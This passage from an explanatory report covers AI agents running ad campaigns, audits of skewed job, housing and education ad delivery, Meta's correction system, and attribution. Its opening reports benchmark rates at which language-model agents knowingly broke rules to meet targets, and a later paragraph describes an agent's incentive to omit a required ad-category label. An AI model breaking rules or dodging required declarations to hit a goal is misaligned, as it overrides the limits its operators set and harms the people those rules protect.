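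Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to reach the target and another that only makes the target's importance clear. Four language models judged whether the agent had intentionally broken a rule. These are the rates for five of the 12 models:

| Model | Target stated as important | Target ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
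| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Softer wording therefore isn't a reliable safeguard, and neither is a newer model. Grok's overall violation rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions, and GPT's from 6.3% to 21.2%. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most violations. When asked to judge their own runs afterward, most of the models that had broken rules labeled more than 80% of their violations as unethical.

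The scenarios deliberately include loopholes and pressure, so the rates don't predict how often agents misbehave in real work. Claude had no failures in 40 scenarios, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%.

Where a rule appears can matter more than the pressure to succeed. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on 97 office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. Some runs added pressure to finish by instructing the agent not to stop early and having the software send it back to work up to six times if it did.

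| Where the rule appears | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In a company document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In a sample of violations that occurred only under pressure, the agents had written down the document's rule before breaking it in 89% of cases. With the rule in a document and pressure to finish, violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The agents could not contact anyone who could grant an exception, so they could comply only by stopping. In a real company, some might have asked for permission instead.

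For the shoe shop, the result suggests putting a rule such as "never advertise a discount we don't offer" in the agent's instructions, not only in a policy file. Even rules in the instructions failed 8.5% of the time under pressure, so the shop still needs its software limits.

### Testing both layers at once

These experiments put language models under pressure to meet a target, but none of them placed a learned ad or recommendation system below the model. Researchers can therefore still only infer from the mathematics how the two layers' errors combine in practice. They could test this in a simulated ad market where they know the true value of every sale. They would run four versions, giving the agent either the true goal or a flawed proxy and the optimizer either accurate or flawed predictions. The errors reinforce each other if the two flaws together reduce true value by more than the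 chain model predicts for independent errors, and partly cancel out if they reduce it by less.

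## Audits that found skewed delivery of housing, job and education ads

An ad order that doesn't mention gender or race can still produce a skewed audience. Researchers have measured this on real ad platforms by buying ads with neutral instructions and checking who saw them.

Suppose the shoe shop wants to hire a sales assistant. Its agent writes a job ad, opens it to every adult in the state and sets the optimization goal to link clicks. None of these choices favors men or women, but the ad may still reach mostly men or mostly women.

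### Three causes of skew

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) names three main causes of skewed delivery: the platform's predictions of relevance, competition among advertisers for some groups, and real differences in how often groups respond. The auction formula shows how each one works. Suppose the job ad has the same figures as the shoe ad: a $5 bid, a 2% estimated click rate and a quality score of 0.02, for a total value of 0.12.

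| Cause | Shop's total value (women / men) | Best rival ad (women / men) | Who sees the job ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly predicts a 1.7% click rate for men | 0.12 / 0.105 | 0.11 / 0.11 | Women |
| Men really click only 1.7% of the time | 0.12 / 0.105 | 0.11 / 0.11 | Women |
| A clothing retailer bids more to reach women | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.13 / 0.11 | Men |

These invented figures show how a small difference can have a large effect. Men are only 15% less likely to click on the job ad, but they never see it because each auction has only one winner. The figures exaggerate the outcome, since predictions and rival bids vary from person to person and real audiences are mixed.

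The auction can't distinguish between the top two rows, but a better model would fix only the wrong prediction. Corpus and Koenecke point out that when groups really respond at different rates, even perfect predictions produce skew, and forcing equal delivery makes the system perform worse.

### Competition for women's attention

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They opened it to all adults and set the same maximum bid for men and women, starting at 20 cents a click. Men received 2.53 million impressions and women 1.98 million, so men saw the ad about 28% more often. The gap was 15% among people aged 18 to 24 and 45% among those aged 35 to 44.

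Women clicked on the ad in 0.167% of impressions, compared with 0.131% for men, so optimizing for clicks would not obviously favor men. Women also used Facebook more actively than men. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached was not significantly related to a country's wealth or to its record on women's education and employment.

The higher price of showing ads to women fits the evidence better. Lambrecht and Tucker found that the bids Facebook recommended were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, on an average of 45 cents. The premium was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44. Data from a separate online retailer suggest why advertisers would pay it. Women who clicked on the retailer's ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart. A STEM ad with the same bid for men and women would therefore lose more of the auctions for women.

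The advertiser's cost report did not show this. The average click cost 12.1 cents for both men and women. An advertiser pays only when it wins an auction, so the average excluded the auctions it lost by bidding too low. An agent that checked from this report whether women cost more to reach would have wrongly concluded that they didn't.

Lambrecht and Tucker call their explanation suggestive because they could not observe the auctions. Ali, Korolova and colleagues added experimental support in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by running one ad at daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changing nothing else. The audience was more than 55% men at very low budgets and less than 45% men at high budgets. An agent can therefore change who sees an ad by changing only its budget. If it divides $50 among ten small campaigns, they may together reach more men than a single $50 campaign would.

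Lambrecht and Tucker found skew in the same direction on three other services, though they ran just one small campaign on each. Women received 44% of impressions on Twitter, 41% on Google's display network (excluding people of unknown gender) and 14% on Instagram. Men also clicked more often on Instagram, so competition may not have been the only cause of the skew there.

### The paired-ad method

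Researchers have to hold competition constant to study the platform's predictions. Ali and colleagues did this with a *paired-ad audit*, which runs two different ads at the same time with the same audience, budget and goal, so that rival advertisers and the time of day affect both equally.

Facebook's reports left out race but included location, so the team built audiences in which location revealed race:

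1. They took North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's name, address and self-reported race.
2. They uploaded 400,000 white voters from the Raleigh-Durham and Wilmington areas and 400,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas. The job ads used a larger version with about 900,000 of each.
3. They ran the ads together and asked Facebook how many people each had reached in each area. They counted a person reached in Raleigh as white and a person reached in Charlotte as Black. About 10% of delivery fell outside these areas, and they left it out.
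4. For the housing ads, they repeated the test with the races swapped between the areas, so that a local taste for cheap houses or luxury rentals would not look like a racial difference.

An audience that is balanced when auditors upload it may become unbalanced when the platform matches people to accounts. When Imana and colleagues uploaded equal numbers of Black and white people to test Meta's correction system, Meta matched more of the white people, and 57% of the reachable audience was white. An ad whose viewers were 57% white would therefore have shown no skew in delivery. This is why the audits compare two ads with each other instead of comparing one ad with an even split.

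Some of Ali and colleagues' housing ads reached an audience that was more than 72% Black, but a plain ad that linked to Google, run at the same time, reached a similar audience. Compared with that ad, the skewed housing ads were the ones whose audience was only 51% Black. Estimated white shares ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses to buy, although the ads had the same targeting and budget.

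### What the job ads and invisible pictures showed

Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and set the optimization goal to link clicks, as the shoe shop's agent did. The audience for lumber job ads was 90% men and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. The audience for janitor ads was more than 65% women and more than 75% Black.

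Two experiments with pictures suggest that the algorithm produced this pattern itself, before learning which ads people clicked on and which they ignored.

In one experiment, researchers ran an ad for bodybuilding and an ad for cosmetics. When the ads contained only a link, the bodybuilding audience was 48% men and the cosmetics audience was 40% men. Adding a headline and text changed little, but adding pictures pushed the bodybuilding audience above 75% men and the cosmetics audience above 90% women. When the researchers swapped the pictures six and a half hours into a run, the gender balance reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked.

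In the other experiment, the team made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent. People saw only a blank white square, but software could still read the image data. When the ads were open to all US adults, the audience was about 58% men for the masculine pictures and about 44% men for the feminine ones. Viewers couldn't tell the ads apart, so their behavior can't explain the gap. Facebook's software must have classified the pictures and predicted who would like them.

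The picture in an ad therefore affects who sees it, even if the directing agent doesn't intend it to. An agent that changes a photo just to freshen up an ad may end up reaching a largely different audience.

Ali and colleagues caution that their results describe their own ads, and that other lumber ads might reach different people. A platform could also defend the job results by arguing that forestry and supermarket jobs call for different experience. If more of the men in the audience had worked in forestry, sending them the lumber ad might be good matching.

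### Pairing jobs with the same qualifications

US law lets employers prefer applicants who have a qualification that the job truly requires, so a platform could defend skewed ad delivery by pointing to differences in qualifications. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) therefore paired jobs that need the same qualifications but are at companies or in industries that employ different shares of women.

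| Job | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%) | Instacart (more than 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19%) | Netflix (35%) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9%) | Reeds Jewelers (62%) |

The sales figures describe car dealers and jewelry stores in general, and the Nvidia figure covers all employees, not only engineers. Anyone qualified to deliver pizza is also qualified to deliver groceries. So if the platform sends the Instacart ad to more women than it sends the pizza ad to, it must be using something other than qualifications, such as past data on who works at each company or clicks on its ads.

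The team ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn, three times per platform, and checked each result with a two-proportion test. This test asks whether two shares differ by more than chance would explain:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women in each ad's audience, n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes, and s is the share of women in the two audiences combined. If the true shares were equal, Z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 less than 5% of the time.

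One of the LinkedIn runs gave these counts:

| Ad | Men | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 54.5% |
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 49.2% |

The combined share is 465/900, or 51.7%, and the square root is 0.033. Z is therefore 0.053/0.033, or about 1.6, which is below 1.96. The skew is not statistically significant, but this doesn't rule one out. The data are compatible with a gap anywhere from about 12 points toward women for Instacart to about 1 point in the opposite direction. LinkedIn also withheld the location of more than 40% of these impressions, so the team could not infer the viewer's gender for those.

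All nine Facebook runs showed significant skew, always in the direction of the existing workforce. Only one of the nine LinkedIn runs did, and barely. Even with no skew, nine such tests would produce at least one significant result 37% of the time. The contrast suggests that skew as large as Facebook's isn't inevitable, though LinkedIn could still have some smaller skew.

The Facebook runs used the "conversions" goal, under which the platform looks for people likely to act on the ad, so Meta could argue that the advertiser had asked for the skew. Imana and colleagues repeated the runs with the "reach" goal, under which the platform only tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps became smaller but were still significant in at least two of the three runs for each job. An agent that switches from conversions to reach can therefore expect less skew, but not a neutral audience.

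Pairing the job ads rules out differences in qualifications as the cause of the skew, but not differences in interest. Women may be more interested in working for Instacart than for Domino's, in which case Facebook's predictions were accurate. An outside audit can't show whether Facebook predicted women's interests accurately or relied on a stereotype. The transparent pictures are stronger evidence of automatic classification, but they also don't show whether the classification predicted people's interests correctly.

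### Education ads

Meta later agreed, in a settlement with the US government, to correct the delivery of housing ads. It extended the correction to job and credit ads, but not to education ads. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) tested whether the older pattern persisted in education ads.

The researchers paired for-profit colleges with public ones. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges, and for-profit colleges have historically marketed heavily to racial minorities. The researchers chose schools that admit at least about half of their applicants and offer online, part-time degrees, so that admission standards and distance would matter little. They ran each ad for a day on a budget of $50 and used the voter-file method to infer race.

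The auditors ran ads for each pair of schools twice with neutral images, which showed a campus or a logo, and twice with images like those in the schools' own ads. These showed a Black person for the for-profit school and a white person for the public one. The figures are the Black share of the for-profit school's audience minus the Black share of the public school's, in percentage points.

| Pair | Neutral ads | Realistic ads |
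|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6 and 7 | 10 and 11 |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3 and 2 | 12 and 13 |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4 and 5 | 9 and 12 |

All of these gaps were significant except the 2-point one. The neutral ads show the platform's part most clearly, because their pictures contained no cue about race. Results for the realistic ads reflect both the school's choice of picture and the platform's response to it. For American InterContinental, the picture accounts for most of the skew.

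The team then tested ads for three for-profit schools that the government had sued or fined over deceptive marketing. In one run, the audience for DeVry University's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. Each ad reached about 1,700 people, and Z was 4.80. Two of the three pairs of schools showed significant skew. These ads may have harmed the people who saw more of them, whereas in the job audits the harm fell on people who never saw the ad.

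Imana and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with a particular school could explain some of the gap. They tried to limit this by choosing schools that were not elite and had no ties to North Carolina. They also argue that disparate impact, an American legal standard, starts with the outcome, so if an audit shows a significant racial difference, the platform has to justify it.

### Placement and goals on Google

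Advertisers on Google can also skew an audience unintentionally by leaving the default placement setting unchanged. *Auditing Google Ad Delivery Optimization for Gender-Based Discrimination in Job Advertisements* (Wu, 2025) describes 61 experiments on Google's Display Network, which places ads on many websites and apps. Job ads with the default setting, which lets them appear anywhere on the network, consistently reached an audience that was 63% men, while ads limited to YouTube's website reached an audience that was 50% men.

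Unlike on Facebook, changing the gender implied by the picture had no consistent effect. Wu's result therefore suggests that the skew came more from where the ads appeared, and so who was there to see them, than from any assessment of the ad's content. An agent that expected every platform to behave like Facebook might focus on pictures and overlook the placement setting.

Corpus and Koenecke studied real advertising instead of ads made for a test. A state agency was using Google Search ads to promote a website for small business owners and wanted to reach men and women equally. Its marketing contractor ran two campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024, identical except that the contractor had Google maximize clicks in one and conversions in the other. A conversion meant a further click on one of the site's useful links.

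Among people whose gender Google had inferred, men saw 55.0% of the ads in the clicks campaign and 48.6% in the conversions campaign. The clicks campaign consistently favored men, while the split in the conversions campaign fluctuated from week to week. Men clicked more often in the clicks campaign, and women were slightly more likely to convert in the conversions campaign. This fits the third cause, a real difference in how men and women respond.

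Corpus and Koenecke treat this explanation as a hypothesis. They compared the audience with the state's population, which is half women, rather than with a second ad running under the same conditions. If more men than women were searching for business advice, that would account for some of the skew, regardless of Google's algorithm. Their figures also leave out everyone whose gender Google couldn't infer.

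The difference between the two campaigns is harder to dismiss because both used the same keywords and ran over the same weeks. The contractor made what looked like a technical choice, and the audience shifted by more than six points. The shoe shop's agent made the same kind of choice when it set the goal to clicks instead of purchases.

### Decisions in the Netherlands and France

Two European equality bodies have held Meta responsible for skewed delivery of job ads. Both cases began with tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which found that Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. The group reported similar patterns in six countries.

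On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). According to a copy of Dotto's report posted on WebJosh, Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and the institute said the company must revise it.

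France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. It found that Meta's system treats Facebook users differently because of their gender and called this indirect discrimination (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies take steps to make the delivery of job ads non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the decision.

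An outsider can show that an audience is skewed, but only Meta has the predictions and bids that would explain why. The Dutch institute therefore made Meta responsible for explaining the skew, and Meta did not succeed. Ali and colleagues warn that the advertiser could also be liable, even for skew it cannot see, so the shoe shop's owner has a reason to care who sees the job ad even if the agent's order was neutral.

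### When a language model gives the order

People designed the ads and chose the instructions in all of these audits, and there seems to be no published audit in which a language model was in charge. However, Ali and colleagues created all of their ads with software through Facebook's programming interface, much as an agent would. Neutral instructions from an agent should therefore produce the same skew.

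The audits can't show how an agent would revise a campaign once it was running. The researchers ran their ads to measure the audience, not to lower the cost of a click, so they had no reason to keep revising their instructions. An agent revises its instructions constantly, usually by changing the picture, budget, goal or placement, all of which the audits found to affect the audience.

Suppose the shop's agent tries five pictures for the job ad, and their audiences are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% men. If each picture reaches the same number of people, the combined audience is half men. The agent then keeps only the picture with the cheapest clicks, as it would for a shoe ad. If that is the first or last picture, the audience becomes 70% women or 70% men, although the agent never used gender as a criterion. The platform's predictions affect which clicks are cheap, so the agent's choice may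 add to the skew the auction already produced.

A language model could also reduce the skew. It may have learned that job ads raise legal questions, and it could use Meta's reports to compare how many men and women an ad reached. An experiment could test whether it would do so without an instruction from the owner.

Such an experiment could extend the method Imana and colleagues used in 2021. Researchers would run two versions of the Domino's and Instacart ad pair side by side for a month, one with fixed instructions and one with an agent that may revise both ads every week to lower the cost per click. The difference in skew between the versions at the end of the month would measure the agent's contribution.

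## Two ways to correct skewed delivery and what they cost

A platform can correct a skewed audience by adjusting its bids in the auction. An advertiser can instead give each group its own campaign and budget. Meta began adjusting bids for American housing ads in January 2023 under a legal settlement, and a state agency tried separate budgets on Google two years later. People, not language models, set up the campaigns in both cases.

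### The settlement between Meta and the Justice Department

The US government sued Meta on June 21, 2022, alleging that its delivery algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other characteristics that housing law protects, and the two sides settled the same day. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law then allowed. It also agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) that would bring the audience of each housing ad closer to the mix of people who could have seen it. Meta then chose to use VRS for job and credit ads too, though the settlement doesn't cover them.

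### How Meta measures and reduces variance

VRS compares two sets of shares. The *eligible ratio* starts with everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions these people received in that time. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of impressions for the housing ad itself. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

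variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, summed over the groups

Suppose a housing ad is open to 1,000 men and 1,000 women. In the past month the women saw 600 ads each and the men 400, so the eligible ratios are 60% and 40%. If women receive 70% of the housing ad's impressions, the variance is

½ (|0.60 − 0.70| + |0.40 − 0.30|) = 0.10, or 10%

Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the baseline. An even split between men and women would also have a variance of 10%, because the baseline depends on how many ads each group sees as well as how many people are in it.

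Meta takes gender from people's profiles. For race it uses four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other) and estimates each person's group from their surname and ZIP code.

While an ad is running, VRS measures its audience at intervals and adjusts the bid with a multiplier:

total value = multiplier × bid × estimated action rate + quality score

For example, the platform predicted that only 1.7% of men would click the shoe shop's job ad. With a $5 bid and a quality score of 0.02, the ad's total value for a man was 0.105, so it lost to a rival at 0.11. A multiplier of 1.1 raises the total to about 0.114, and the job ad wins.

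A machine learning model sets a multiplier that raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. It receives the latest variance figures and a numerical summary of the viewer. As Imana and colleagues explain, it doesn't receive the viewer's gender or race. The summary must therefore carry some indirect information about gender or race for the adjustment to work. The advertiser never learns what the multiplier was or how it affected the cost.

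The settlement left open how much VRS had to achieve. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets that the two sides had agreed on, which rose in stages during 2023. For housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, these are the shares of ads that had to stay within each limit:

| Limit on variance | By April 2023 | By December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% |
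| Gender, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% |

The targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions were slightly lower.

An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, had to verify every four months that Meta had met the requirements. A U.S. Department of Justice case summary lists five of the firm's reports, the last updated in December 2024. Meta pays Guidehouse and supplies the data the firm uses to recalculate each ad's variance. Guidehouse runs no ads of its own and receives no information about costs.

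### What the correction did to real ads

Imana and colleagues carried out the first independent test of VRS on live ads. In each test, they ran two copies of the same ad, one labeled as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and one without the label. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the team instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The team tested every ad three times for race and three times for gender, which made 36 pairs.

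Without VRS, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was less to correct for gender, because the variance without VRS was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

The team couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so it estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of all its ads that ran with VRS. That is partly circular, since ads tend to look close to their own average. But the estimate, 42% Black and 58% white, is close to the makeup of the reachable audience, which was 57% white. The hair-product ad also shows the effect without any baseline. Its audience was 60% to 65% Black without VRS and 43% to 44% with it.

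On average, the copies with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people for the same money, and each person reached cost 12.02% more. This is probably because the corrected ad has to win auctions it would otherwise have lost, which takes higher bids. The two copies went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other. Rival advertisers may therefore have affected them differently, but that should largely even out over 36 pairs.

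Some of the lost reach was among groups that VRS might have been expected to help. In four of the six pairs for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it under VRS. Imana and colleagues call this *leveling down*, where the shares become more equal because the better-served group loses reach while the other group gains none.

The team then labeled the hair-product ad as a job ad and as a credit ad. Its audience was 55% to 60% Black, much closer to the uncorrected result than to the housing result. The variance from the estimated baseline was 13% to 18%, compared with 1% to 2% under the housing label. Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for jobs and credit, and it may apply looser ones. The test used only one ad, repeated three times for each label, but it gives the shoe shop little reason to expect VRS to balance the audience for its job ad.

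### A fairness target that is also a proxy

The settlement was meant to give people a fairer chance of seeing housing ads. Its target is a proxy for that purpose, and a system could meet the target in several ways without making people's chances fairer.

The variance formula counts impressions, not people. If men and women have equal eligible ratios, an ad has a variance of zero when 100 men each see it once and one woman sees it 100 times. Counting people reached would fix this, and Imana and colleagues recommend it.

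The coverage targets also count every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. By the end of 2023, 19% of larger housing ads could exceed the 10% limit for race, and the targets didn't specify which ones. To see how much this could matter, the team took almost 33,000 American political ads from 2024, with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. The exempt 19% would account for about 19% of impressions if they were chosen at random, but 78.9% if they were the largest ads. At the 5% limit, which 39% of ads may exceed, the largest 39% would account for 90.3% of impressions.

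These figures assume that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ads do. They also describe what the targets permit, and there is no evidence that Meta has spared its biggest advertisers from correction. Guidehouse could check whether it has, because it receives the number of impressions for each ad.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) points out that VRS also ignores disability, national origin and combinations of characteristics. An ad shown only to equal numbers of Black men and white women could look balanced by race and by gender, even though no Black woman ever sees it. Ebadolahi also argues that a fairness goal shouldn't depend on past ad delivery. The eligible ratio does, so if the platform has shown one group fewer ads for years, the baseline carries that disparity forward.

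Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about omitted attributes applies here too. The target covers shares of impressions but omits reach and cost, and both got worse in the experiments. Requiring that the total number of people reached not fall would account for reach, but someone would have to pay for the extra impressions. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could pay part of the cost.

### The settlement in 2026

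Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither side seems to have announced an extension or said whether Meta still runs VRS. If oversight ended as planned, Meta no longer has to meet the coverage targets or report to a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but it sets no numerical limit on variance.

Meta's separate rules on targeting stayed in force after that date. On July 9, 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, recorded that American advertisers still had to declare housing, job and financial ads and accept restricted targeting for them.

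Outsiders could repeat the paired test to find out whether VRS is still working. All 36 pairs cost at most $1,440, and three pairs of the hair-product ad would cost $120.

### Splitting the budget

In a *budget split*, the advertiser replaces one campaign with several, each with its own budget and aimed at one group. In a campaign aimed at women, the algorithm can still choose which women see the ad, but it can't spend that campaign's budget on men.

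Imana and colleagues compared this method with VRS, using the same six ads in another 36 pairs. Each pair consisted of a single $20 campaign with VRS and four separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of pairs, the four separate campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. A fairer audience can therefore cost less than it does with VRS.

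The comparison is incomplete because the results for the split cover reach and cost but not variance. The team acknowledges that equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. If the split left more skew than VRS did, some of its savings came from correcting less. The team also knew everyone's race and gender in advance from voter records, and an ordinary advertiser doesn't have that information.

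### A state agency's campaign on Google

Corpus and Koenecke tried a budget split under more ordinary conditions. They applied it to both of the state agency's Google Search campaigns, one maximizing clicks and the other conversions, to get closer to the even audience the agency wanted.

Google sorts users into male, female and unknown. Separate campaigns for men and women would leave out everyone in the unknown category, who may be more likely to be poor or non-binary. For a public service that is a serious omission. Google doesn't let advertisers target unknown users alone, but it does let them add these users to a campaign for men or for women. Corpus and Koenecke therefore alternated between two arrangements for six weeks in early 2025:

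- one campaign for women, and one for men and unknown users;
- one campaign for men, and one for women and unknown users.

Half of the budget went to each gender. The table shows men's share of the total for men and women, leaving out unknown users:

| Targeting | Spending, clicks campaign | Impressions, clicks campaign | Impressions, conversions campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (original) | 56.3% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
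| One gender plus unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One gender only | 49.9% | 52.2% | 52.6% |

Targeting one gender at a time gave the agency almost exact control over spending but less control over who saw the ads. In the clicks campaign, men still received 52.2% of impressions. In the conversions campaign, separate targeting turned a slight skew toward women into a larger one toward men.

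The reason appears to be that women cost more to reach. From the figures for the clicks campaign, an impression for a woman cost about 10% more than one for a man, so equal money bought fewer of them. To buy equal numbers of impressions, an advertiser has to divide the budget in proportion to the costs:

women's budget ÷ men's budget = women's cost per impression ÷ men's cost per impression

At a 10% difference, a daily budget of $65 would be split into about $34 for women and $31 for men. Changing the budgets may change the costs, so Corpus and Koenecke advise advertisers to keep updating the split.

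The version that included unknown users did less to correct the skew than the paper suggests. The paper concludes that it "enforces parity in spend" because the 99% confidence interval for men's share of spend, 49.5% to 56.8%, includes 50%. But the interval also includes the original 56.3%. A short test with few results produces a wide interval, which makes this standard of parity easier to meet. In the clicks campaign, men's share of impressions fell only from 55.0% to 54.7%, and the interval of 53.3% to 56.1% excludes 50%. At the original campaign's scale, the ads would reach about 400 more women with this change, compared with more than 4,000 under single-gender targeting.

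Nobody knows how many of the unknown users were men, so Corpus and Koenecke simulated several possibilities. The estimates hardly changed when they assumed that half of the unknown users were men, or that the share of men was the same as among the other users. The estimates showed more skew toward men when they assumed 58%, an outside estimate of the share of men among all Google users.

### Which correction costs less

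Corpus and Koenecke found that cost per impression rose as the targeting became narrower. The original campaigns were the cheapest, the single-gender campaigns were the most expensive, and those with unknown users fell in between. This is consistent with the finding that budget splits save money, because Imana and colleagues compared a split with VRS, while Corpus and Koenecke compared one with no correction. A split could cost more than an uncorrected campaign and still cost less than VRS.

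The costs from the two sets of results can't be compared directly. One team measured the cost per person on Meta, using uploaded lists of people whose race and gender it knew, while the other measured the cost per impression among people searching Google in one state. Google also has no equivalent of VRS.

The Google comparison also has a timing problem, because the original campaigns ran from April to November 2024 and the split ran in January and February 2025. Prices may have changed between those periods for reasons unrelated to the split. New campaigns also often perform worse during their learning phase, so some of the extra cost might have disappeared in a longer test. Running the uncorrected, split and VRS versions at the same time on Meta would show what each correction costs there.

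### What a directing agent could correct

The shoe shop's agent can't split the budget for its job ad by gender. Meta's developer rules, *Special Ad Categories*, bar advertisers in the United States from choosing a gender for housing, job or financial ads. The age range must normally run from 18 to 65 and over, and the ad must cover at least a 15-mile radius around any chosen place. Advertisers can't target ZIP codes or use audiences modeled on existing customers. They can't use bid multipliers either, so the agent can't copy what VRS does. Meta's software returns an error if the agent tries any of these.

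These rules keep employers from hiding job ads from women, but they also keep an employer from spending more to reach women to whom the algorithm hasn't shown the ad. Only the platform can make that correction, and its correction for job ads appears to be weak.

The rules depend on the agent, which must declare whether each campaign belongs to a special category. In the experiments, the housing label raised the cost per person reached by 12%, so an agent told to reach people cheaply has a reason to leave the label off. Meta uses human reviewers and machine learning to look for undeclared ads, and may pause the ones it finds. The shop's software could catch a missing label earlier by asking the owner to confirm the category before any campaign starts.

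Some permitted choices could still reduce the skew in the job ad. The audits suggest that optimizing for reach would narrow the skew but not remove it. The agent could also loosen a cap on costs. Corpus and Koenecke warn that a low cap on cost per action keeps ads away from groups that are expensive to reach, even though the cap applies to everyone equally. If different pictures draw different audiences, the agent could keep several running on fixed budgets instead of moving all the money to the one with the cheapest clicks. Nobody seems to have tested this last method as a correction, and choosing pictures to attract one gender might create new legal problems for the employer.

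For ads outside the special categories, such as those for shoes or a business website, the agent can split the budget by gender and update the split as costs change. Software is well suited to this repetitive arithmetic. On Meta, though, dividing the shoe shop's purchases evenly between a campaign for men and one for women would lengthen the learning phase from five days to ten. The agent also can't correct the skew by race, which was larger in the experiments, because Meta's reports don't include race.

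An agent may even undo the platform's correction. Suppose VRS starts spending more of a housing ad's budget on men, who cost more to reach. The agent doesn't see the multiplier, only that clicks have become more expensive. It might respond as it would for a shoe ad, by switching to a picture that draws cheaper clicks from women. That would push the audience back toward the original skew, and VRS would have to raise its bids for men again.

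## What platform experiments and reports can tell the directing agent

The shoe shop's agent judges its campaigns by the sales in Meta's reports, but the ads didn't cause all of those sales. An *attributed conversion* is a purchase or other action that the platform credits to an ad, usually because the person recently saw or clicked it. An *incremental conversion* is one that would not have happened without the ad. Suppose the shop spends $1,000 a week on each of two campaigns. One is a prospecting campaign, which is meant to reach new customers. The other shows ads to people who have already visited the shop's website, many of whom were going to buy anyway.

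| Campaign | Weekly spending | Attributed sales | Incremental sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospecting | $1,000 | 40 | 30 |
| Past visitors | $1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | $2,000 | 140 | 40 |

The reported cost per sale is $25 for prospecting and $10 for past visitors, so the agent moves the whole budget to past visitors. If each extra dollar in a campaign brings in as much as the one before, reported sales rise from 140 to 200, while the sales caused by the ads fall from 40 to 20. Moving the whole budget to prospecting would have cut reported sales to 80 but raised ad-caused sales to 60.

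The platform's algorithm can make the same mistake within a single campaign by targeting people who would buy anyway. The agent's error and the algorithm's then reinforce each other.

### How large the gap can be

eBay found an extreme case when it stopped buying some of its search ads. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe large field experiments on the company's ads, including those that appeared when people searched for the eBay brand. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine and sees no ad can simply click the ordinary result for the site. In their *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"*, the three economists report that total clicks from Microsoft's MSN to eBay were 5.6% lower after eBay suspended these ads there. Part of that drop could have been seasonal, so they used clicks from Google,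 where eBay was still buying the ads, as a control. They concluded that the brand ads had no measurable short-term benefit, although an attribution report would have credited them with sales.

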